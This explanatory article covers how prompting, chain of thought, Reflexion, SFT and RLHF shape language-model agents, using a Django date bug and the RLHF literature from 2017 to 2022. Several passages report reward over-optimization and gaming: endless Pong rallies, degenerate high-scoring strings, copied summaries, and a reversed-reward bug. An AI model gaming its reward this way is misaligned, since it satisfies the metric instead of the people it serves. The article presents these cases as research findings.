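# Prompting, chain-of-thought, Reflexion and RLHF in AI agents, and the SFT-then-RLHF training pipeline

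## Four methods and where each one acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results. A coding agent, for instance, searches files, edits them and runs tests. Developers can shape an agent by changing the text the model reads while it works or by training the model further. Three well-known methods, prompting, chain of thought and Reflexion, change the text. A fourth, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model, usually after a simpler kind of training called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Today's coding agents combine changes to the text with further training.

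### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a typical model has a fixed list of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). To produce an answer, software repeatedly runs the model, picks one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position, it predicts the next token, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

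A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues the text it is given, and the continuation may not be an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since a list of quiz questions is one plausible continuation.

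In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model already fits this definition, because the situation is the text so far and the actions are the tokens or whole replies the model might produce. Some replies are plain text, and others are commands to outside software. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two because plain text doesn't change the outside world, while a command such as a search or a file edit fetches information or alters something.

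A language model can write a command but cannot run it. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model alone is not an agent, and that it needs at least memory that carries over between calls and tools that act on its surroundings. The scaffold, which is the software around the model together with its prompts and tools, supplies both. It sends the model a prompt, executes the action the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Many writers now call the scaffold a "harness", and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation for Claude Code, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

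Scaffolds can make a large difference. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark, Gertler and colleagues report that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in the OpenCode scaffold and 12% in Cursor. The comparison covered only 50 tasks and did not hold computing effort equal, so the sixfold gap is at best a rough indication of the scaffold's effect.

### What the model reads and what its weights hold

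A model's context is the text it receives on a given call. Its maximum length is the context window, which for GPT-5 is 400,000 tokens including the output. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe it as a function without memory that can receive anything new since training only through its input. A fact can therefore reach an answer only if training left it in the weights or if a person, a tool or the scaffold put it in the context.

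Context is easy to change and inspect, and its effect ends when the text is removed. Changing the weights takes data and computing time, and it affects every later conversation. The result is also much harder to inspect, because what the model learned isn't stored as readable text. Even so, van Duijn and colleagues judge that learning from context alone limits how far a model can adapt to a new environment.

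*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to organize a survey of methods that improve an agent through feedback in words, sorting them by when the words take effect. Language can define the task before work begins, guide the model during the work without changing its weights, or enter training and change the weights. For example, a remark that step 3 contains an error redirects one attempt if the model reads it during the task, but can change how the model behaves from then on if developers train on it.

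The survey states that several methods fit more than one of its groups. Its group for feedback during the work is also very broad, since it includes both corrections that last for a single attempt and notes that the scaffold saves for later attempts. For agents, it helps to separate these because Reflexion acts between attempts.

### One bug, several methods

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once misread some web dates with two-digit years. Jensen reported the problem in *django.utils.http.parse_http_date two digit year check is incorrect*. Under RFC 7231, a web standard, a two-digit year that appears to be more than 50 years in the future means the most recent past year with the same last two digits. Django instead used a fixed cutoff, reading 00 to 69 as 2000 to 2069 and 70 to 99 as 1970 to 1999. In 2017, it would therefore have read a year written as 69 as 2069, 52 years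 ahead, instead of 1969.

Volunteers took about two years to close the ticket. *SWE-Replay* (2026) lists the repair among the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems in which an agent must modify a real code repository to match a description. An agent assigned this repair can serve as an example.

Prompting means writing the text that the model starts from, which includes instructions, background and sometimes a few worked examples. Here the prompt contains Jensen's ticket, a list of tools for reading and editing files and running tests, and perhaps a house rule that every fix needs a new test. The prompt affects the model only as long as the scaffold keeps it in the context. Some scaffolds make standing instructions last across runs by reloading them from a file at the start of each one.

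Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in steps before its answer. Researchers first obtained it with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", and many newer models write it without being asked because their training rewarded it. Barolo gives the usual explanation of why it helps. A model has a fixed number of layers, so an immediate answer uses very little computation, whereas written steps spread the work over many tokens. On the date bug, the agent might write that the cutoff of 70 is a constant, that the rule in the ticket depends on today's date, and that the two must therefore diverge over time. These steps stay in the context and influence the code that follows. They are lost with the context when the run ends unless somebody saves them.

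Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, acts after a failure. The agent writes a short lesson, the scaffold stores it, and the model reads it before the next attempt. The agent's first patch might be the same as Jensen's, which moved the cutoff from 70 to 50 and kept the rest of the logic, according to the copy on Django's tracker. A test with the clock set to 2020 would expose the mistake. A date ending in 60 should mean 2060, only 40 years ahead, but the patched code returns 1960, which the old code got right. After the failed run, the agent might note that no fixed cutoff can satisfy the rule, that the code must compare the year with the current one, and that the tests need a fixed clock.

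A reviewer on the ticket made much the same objection to Jensen's patch, and the final fix does compare the year with the current one. The agent's note works only while the scaffold keeps it. If somebody deletes the file, the model is as likely to make the mistake as before. The scaffold also keeps bad lessons as long as good ones, and Tayal and colleagues warn that errors in poor memories carry over to later attempts.

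All of this requires a model that can read a ticket, write Python and produce commands in the right format. Those abilities come from the weights, and one published case shows how much the weights can supply. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of coding agents that receive incomplete instructions, includes a passage of reasoning by the model Qwen 3 Coder. The study does not name the task, but the details match the Django bug. In the passage, the model cites an older web standard and a convention from the C language, and calls the cutoff of 70 arbitrary. The fix that followed was correct. The researchers attribute this to the model's internal knowledge, since the model had explored little of the code. That knowledge was slightly imprecise, as the model mentions a 50-year window only as something that many systems use, while Jensen's ticket quotes it as a requirement. Here chain of thought only put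 into the context what the model had already learned in training.

SFT is a form of supervised learning, which means learning from examples that include the desired answer. Developers continue training a base model on prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce those responses token by token. This teaches it to treat Jensen's ticket as a job to do instead of a text to continue. For a coding agent, the examples may be complete repairs, with every command in order.

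In RLHF, people compare several replies to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements as a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that replies with a high reward become more likely. Lambert points out that SFT pushes the model towards one particular text, while RLHF rates the response as a whole and also shows the model which kinds of response to avoid. RLHF would probably improve how the agent reports its work, for example by making it write a summary that the maintainers can follow or state plainly that one test still fails. It would probably not teach the agent anything about two-digit years.

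| Method or training step | When it acts | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | From the start of a run | The context | While the text stays in the context |
| Chain of thought | During a run | The context, to which the model adds its own steps | Usually one run |
| Reflexion | Between attempts | Stored notes that the model reads next time | As long as the scaffold keeps the notes |
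| SFT (the usual preparation for RLHF) | In training | The weights, towards example responses | All later runs, until further training |
| RLHF | In training | The weights, towards responses with a high reward | All later runs, until further training |

Training can also leave habits that a prompt does not easily undo. In *Ambig-SWE*, agents were meant to ask questions when an issue lacked vital information. Qwen 3 Coder often started work without asking any, even though its instructions allowed questions, so the experiment needed a compulsory stage in which the model could write only questions.

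### How a run becomes training data

Developers can easily move a lesson from text into the weights, because scaffolds can record what happens. A log of the date repair would include the ticket, the reasoning, each command, the failed test and the note. Tayal and colleagues describe how developers collect such records of both successes and failures and fine-tune the model on comparisons between them. The attempt with the cutoff of 50 and the later attempt that passed would make a natural pair, and a test program determined which was better, without a human judge. Developers could also train on the successful attempt alone, using SFT. In both cases, a lesson that began as a line in a notes file may end up in the weights, and the model would then no longer need the note.

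Records like these are on-policy data, meaning the model being trained produced them. (Lambert notes that people who work on preferences use the term more loosely, to include text from a slightly earlier version of the model.) The patch that Django's volunteers finally accepted would be off-policy. It is correct, but this model might not have reached it through its own steps.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that repairs the bug one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and, if its attempts are independent, a pass@10 of about 89%. Training that raises pass@1 may therefore have taught the model something new, or only made it more reliable at a repair it could already find occasionally.

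*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* notes that developers reportedly optimise some models for particular scaffolds. A model may get different results in two scaffolds because it was trained with one of them.

### Two open questions

These definitions leave open why SFT followed by RLHF became the standard way to turn a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the order famous in 2022, and Lambert still calls it canonical. But a developer could stop after SFT, which many people in 2023 thought was enough, or skip SFT and start reinforcement learning on the base model. By 2026 the leading recipes have further stages, including reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, which also raises the question of how far the old order still holds.

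It is just as unclear what each method adds to the others. If an agent repairs the date bug, the reason may be the wording of the ticket, the written reasoning or the note from the failed attempt. Pretraining alone may also explain the repair, since the fix has been public for years and the model may have read it, in which case the note added nothing. It is even harder to tell what each method adds to safety. A rule in the prompt works only while the model can read it and follows it. RLHF in its original form, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, treats one prompt and one reply as the whole episode, which is weak preparation for an agent that may do no damage until its twentieth command.

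## How supervised fine-tuning came to precede RLHF, 2017 to 2022

RLHF is older than ChatGPT, and its first well-known version did not begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI applied the method first to simulated robots, then to summaries, and then to general instructions. SFT became the first step during this period, partly for practical reasons and partly for a reason that can be shown with a short formula.

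### Learning from preferences alone, 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily demonstrate. One example is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Steering the robot by hand is hard, and writing a scoring rule for a good flip is just as hard, but anyone can watch two clips and pick the better one.

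"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) started with a policy network with random weights. The policy acted in a simulator while people compared pairs of its clips, each one to two seconds long. At the same time, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy learned to increase the predicted reward. Training a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents improved on most of them but never beat the first level of Q*bert.

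Two difficulties from these experiments returned later with language models. When the researchers trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of a run, the policy soon reached situations that those comparisons did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The other difficulty was exploration, because ordinary reinforcement learning needs some success to learn from, and in the driving game Enduro a policy that acts at random seldom overtakes another car. Human feedback did better because the labelers rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

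RLHF can start from a random policy in a simulator because people can rank even a robot's random movements. A language model with random weights would write strings of unrelated tokens, which people could not rank. Language models therefore needed some training before RLHF, though not necessarily SFT. Researchers first added human demonstrations to RLHF in games. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 trained an agent on human play before preference learning began. In the comparisons, they also assumed that human play was always better than the agent's.

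### Straight from GPT-2, 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's main language model at the time. Because of pretraining, the model could already write fluent English before reinforcement learning began.

In two of their tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. The researchers first trained it further on books in general, but not on examples of the style they wanted. Labelers then chose the best of four continuations. Training on just 5,000 of these choices produced text that people preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

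Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of training GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. One model went straight to reinforcement learning with 60,000 human labels. The other had SFT on human-written summaries before the same reinforcement learning. The labelers preferred the model without SFT in 80% of the Reddit comparisons and 74% of the news comparisons. They also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons.

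The explanation was that this model mostly copied. It took 71% of its summary sentences for Reddit and 98% for news whole from the source, compared with 6% and 30% for the model that had SFT first. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Copying also made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, the copying model was accurate in 26 for Reddit and 29 for news. The model with SFT was accurate in 11 and 20, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. However, the SFT model scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with human-written summaries.

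This early test did not clearly favor doing SFT first, but its labels were poor. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labelers only about 40%, where chance would give 25%. Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality. They had collected labels continuously while the model trained, which made careless work hard to catch, and they recommended collecting them in batches instead.

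### SFT first, 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, followed that advice and also settled on the order that later became standard. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on about 123,000 Reddit posts with summaries by each post's writer, then collected comparisons and began reinforcement learning.

In this design, the SFT model generated many of the summaries that labelers compared, supplied the starting weights for both the policy and the reward model, and served as a fixed reference that the policy had to stay close to. A base model would have worked poorly in each role because it has no particular tendency to summarize.

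Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times the size. The models trained with feedback also wrote longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of their advantage over SFT at 6.7 billion parameters.

The copying problem had also disappeared, with the models trained on feedback taking about as much wording from the posts as the SFT models did. It is hard to say which change fixed it, because Stiennon and colleagues started from SFT but also used larger models and trained their labelers closely. The labelers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

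The comparison with SFT also leaves open how far SFT alone could have gone. The feedback took labelers thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, so Stiennon and colleagues could not put the same effort into better demonstrations.

### What each stage computes

The SFT loss for one example, which training tries to make small, is

L(π) = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

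Here x is the prompt, such as a Reddit post, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the human-written response. The policy π is the model, and π(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability it assigns to the second token given the prompt and the first token. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability near 1 to every token in the human-written response.

Stiennon and colleagues list three problems with supervised fine-tuning. The loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also trains the model to imitate bad demonstrations as well as good ones. And in use, the model continues its own text instead of a person's, so it can drift into situations the examples never covered.

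Comparisons address some of this. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the usual reason for collecting them after demonstrations: good demonstrations are expensive, and it is often much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. For one comparison, the loss of the reward model r is

L(r) = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

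where r(x, y⁺) is the reward of the response the labeler preferred, r(x, y⁻) is the reward of the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts an even chance for each. A lead of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 means 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Christiano and colleagues had used it for their video clips, adding up the rewards over each clip.

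The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change it. Developers therefore choose a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set the average reward of the human-written summaries to 0.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

E is the average over prompts x and over responses y that the policy generates. π₀ is the SFT model, and π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model assign to the whole response. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

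Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy that started from GPT-2's descendant and was rewarded for positive sentiment. Without a penalty for straying from natural language, it produced meaningless strings that scored well, such as "easily easily easily". In another run, the penalty kept the text fluent even though a bug had reversed the sign of the reward. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else.

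Both teams maximized J with proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, predicts the scores. PPO raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored higher than predicted and lowers it in those that scored lower. To limit each update, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the policy wrote the batch. This limit applies to one round at a time, while the KL penalty measures the distance from the SFT model over the whole run.

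### Why good responses must already be likely

The best possible policy under J has an exact form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their training on a task with a known reward:

π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The new probability of a response is its SFT probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. The formula implies that r(x, y) = β log( π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into J leaves, for each prompt, β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π′. The policy cannot change Z(x), and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π′. (In 2023 the same formula became the basis of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which does without a separate reward model.)

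Suppose the SFT model can produce only three summaries of a post. Most of the time it repeats the opening line, sometimes it writes a vague summary, and once in a hundred attempts it writes an accurate and complete one.

| Summary | SFT probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the opening line | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Vague | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
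| Accurate and complete | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At β = 1, the three factors are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e³ ≈ 20.1. The products are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which add up to 1.69. Dividing each product by 1.69 gives the new probabilities. The best summary is now about twelve times as likely as before, but the vague one is still more likely because it started with a much higher probability. Halving β to 0.5 squares the factors, so the best summary's factor rises to 403 and it becomes the most likely of the three. The average reward rises from 0.32 under SFT to 0.82 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 0.5.

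Now suppose that the starting model writes the good summary only once in a million attempts, as a base model might, and that the probability the good summary loses goes to the vague one. Even at β = 0.5, the good summary's new probability is only about 1 in 7,000. If its starting probability were zero, no reward could raise it.

In practice the obstacle is greater, because PPO does not compute this formula and learns only from responses that the policy generates. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the next system in this line, trained on 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. A good kind of response that turns up 1% of the time would appear about 2,560 times in such a run, which is plenty to learn from because lessons carry over between similar prompts. One that turns up once in a million times would probably never appear. SFT can make such a rare response frequent enough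 for reinforcement learning to then make it common. A base model that already gives good responses fairly often, or a prompt that draws them out, would meet the same need.

The formula describes an ideal policy that training may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues found a clear gap between their policies and the ideal after two million sampled continuations, and more training largely closed it. How far a policy moves therefore depends only partly on β. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. With that value, the formula would give practically all the probability in the example to the third summary.

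### When the reward model is wrong

If the third summary were bad and the reward model overrated it, the same arithmetic would still make it common. Such mistakes matter more when the policy is optimized harder.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the labelers' approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. The most heavily optimized summaries were long and odd, though they still gave the rough gist of the original post.

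Several weaknesses in the reward models help explain this. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. A smaller reward model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. This was probably because more than half of the training posts came from a relationship forum, where the question often fits.

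Methods other than PPO also expose such errors. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they selected with the reward model. Optimizing any imperfect score seems to do harm past some point.

This gives the KL penalty a second purpose besides keeping the policy's outputs varied. The reward model was trained mostly on text from the SFT model and closely related models, so its scores are most reliable on similar text, and the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to that text. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. The endless rallies in Pong occurred when they trained without fresh comparisons.

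### InstructGPT, 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the three stages to GPT-3 and to a wide range of requests, from story writing to questions about code. They hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that included recognizing sensitive content, and trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights.

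| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 13,000 | Mostly labelers | A model answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Mostly customers | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | About 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing; the reward model gave the scores |

One practical reason for starting with SFT was a lack of instruction prompts. Customers seldom sent direct instructions to plain GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first ones. OpenAI used these to train an early SFT model, and customers who tried that model from early 2021 supplied most of the prompts for the later stages.

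Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking 4 responses yields 6 pairs and ranking 9 yields 36. But the pairs overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all pairs from a prompt together. They used one reward model with 6 billion weights for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable and took much more compute.

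Labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the reward model could not be expected to predict their choices much more accurately than that. In a test with separate groups of labelers, it predicted 72% of the choices of people whose rankings it had trained on and 70% of the choices of others. It learned the preferences of a small group, mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's instructions.

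Each episode in InstructGPT's training was a single reply, so the model was not trained to take a series of actions. OpenAI had, however, already used human feedback to train WebGPT, a model that operates a web browser.

### Four methods on one scale

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare outputs from plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a good prompt, SFT models and RLHF models against those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. This was an early measurement of what each step adds to the one before it. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

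Plain GPT-3 came last. A few-shot prompt, which places worked examples before the request, improved it a good deal, but SFT did better still and PPO did best. To find a strong prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour writing candidates, and they kept the one that earned GPT-3 the highest reward. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to few-shot-prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger.

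The experiment does not cleanly separate the steps on this scale. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time and prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, so these two results alone would not place SFT above a good prompt. The SFT model in the comparison was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while PPO started from a different model trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The gain from SFT to PPO therefore includes the effects of a different training recipe as well as a large amount of extra human data. The experiment shows that RLHF improved on SFT, but not whether SFT had to come first, because no model went straight from GPT-3 to reinforcement learning.

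The ranking of the four methods also depends on the measure. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. An automatic classifier rated InstructGPT's text slightly less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful language. But when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, the average toxicity scores at 175 billion parameters were 0.40 for InstructGPT, 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for SFT.

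RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including bad ones. This fits how the labelers were told to rank outputs during training, with helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They were told to reverse that priority only in the final evaluations.

### Side effects and cost

Training on preferences made the models worse at some tasks GPT-3 could already do. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better.

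| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning with numbers) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". SFT accounts for some of it, and PPO for most of the drop in reading and translation. To reduce the losses, they added a term to the reinforcement learning objective, γ E[ log π(x) ], where x is here a piece of pretraining text and γ, set to 27.8, sets the term's weight. The term rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text well. It recovered most of the losses and hardly changed the labelers' preferences. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained this way.

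A stronger KL penalty also holds the policy near an earlier model, but in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model it did not eliminate the performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. The losses remained even at 100 times the usual strength, with GPT-3 itself as the reference, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which probably explains why it did little to protect skills that those prompts rarely required.

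SFT and reinforcement learning took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second. SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix took 60, so together they added less than 2%. On requests from OpenAI's customers, this extra training raised labelers' ratings more than making the model 100 times larger did.

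## Prompting models to reason and use tools, 2020 to 2022

InstructGPT gave better answers than GPT-3 because OpenAI had changed the model's weights. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Google also found that a base model could do much more when they changed only the prompt. They first gave the model a few solved examples, and by late 2022 they had prompts that made it reason in writing and use a search tool.

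### Examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task on thousands of labeled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a few examples into GPT-3's prompt, without changing its weights. A few-shot prompt for translation lists some English sentences with their French versions and ends with a new English sentence. A base model will probably continue with the French version. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction.

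On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. The examples presumably did not supply the facts, so they must mostly have clarified the task and the form of the answer. Brown and colleagues left open how much a model learns a new task from its prompt and how much it only recognizes one from pretraining. Larger models often benefited more from examples.

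### One problem, five prompts

Few-shot prompting did little for problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After a solved example that gave only the answer, the model replied that 27 apples were left. The researchers then added the working to the example, which was about tennis balls: 5 to start with, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then answered correctly, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

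The "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues were a forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes them as intermediate computations used mainly for problems about programs.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got much of the same effect without examples by starting the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". They ran the model once to produce the reasoning, then again with that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" added to the prompt, so that a program could pick out the number.

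In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled many chains for the same problem and took a majority vote on the final answers. The table shows how each method would handle the apple problem. It also gives PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, using figures collected by Kojima and colleagues. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

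| Method | What the model receives | PaLM 540B on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The apple problem and a cue for the answer | 12.5% |
| Few-shot | Solved problems with answers only, then the apple problem | 17.9% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | The apple problem and "Let's think step by step" | 43.0% |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Eight solved problems with their working, then the apple problem | 56.9% |
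| Few-shot chain of thought with self-consistency | The same prompt 40 times, followed by a vote | 74.4% |

A prompt with eight worked examples beat the earlier GSM8K record of 55%. That record was set by a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training problems, with a second model trained to check its answers.

The step-by-step phrase more than tripled the score of PaLM, which had no training on instructions. It also raised the score of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, from 10.4% to 40.7%. The phrase therefore did not depend on SFT or RLHF to work, and the ability must have come largely from pretraining.

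The gains depended on model size and on the task. Wei and colleagues found that few-shot chains of thought helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with a standard prompt. Even large models gained almost nothing on single-step problems. Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

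Some apparent gains from step-by-step reasoning came from how the researchers extracted the direct answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, reasoning seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. When Kojima and colleagues used the plain cue "The answer is" in both conditions, accuracy was 54.3% for direct answers and 52.3% with reasoning.

### How the vote works

If aᵢ is the final answer of chain i, self-consistency chooses the answer a with the largest count

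N(a) = 1(a₁ = a) + 1(a₂ = a) + … + 1(aₘ = a)

where m is the number of chains and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The method relies on wrong chains disagreeing with one another. Suppose a model reaches 9 apples in 40% of its chains and no single wrong number in more than 10%. One chain is then right 40% of the time, but a vote over 40 chains will almost always produce 9. If the model made the same slip in most chains, the vote would settle on the wrong number more firmly than a single chain does.

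Wang and colleagues found larger gains in larger models. On GSM8K, voting raised accuracy from 4.1% to 7.3% for a model with 20 billion parameters, from 17.1% to 27.7% for one with 137 billion, and from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM. Weighting each vote by the chain's probability made no real difference, because the model assigned about the same probability to good and bad chains. Sampling 40 chains takes about 40 times as many output tokens as sampling one. The method also requires short answers that a program can match, so it can't be used to choose between two essays.

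### Why written steps can help

A chain of thought spreads the computation over many tokens. It also stores intermediate results, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3" for the apple problem, it only has to compute 3 + 6.

For a problem x, the probability of an answer a after written reasoning is

π(a | x) = Σᵣ π(r | x) · π(a | x, r)

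where the sum runs over all the chains r that the model might write. The first factor is the probability of the chain, and the second is the probability of the answer once the chain is in the context. Reasoning helps if the model often writes steps that make the right answer likely. A small model that writes mostly bad steps can lose by it, as Wei and colleagues observed. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt samples one r, while self-consistency samples many and so estimates which answer has the largest total.

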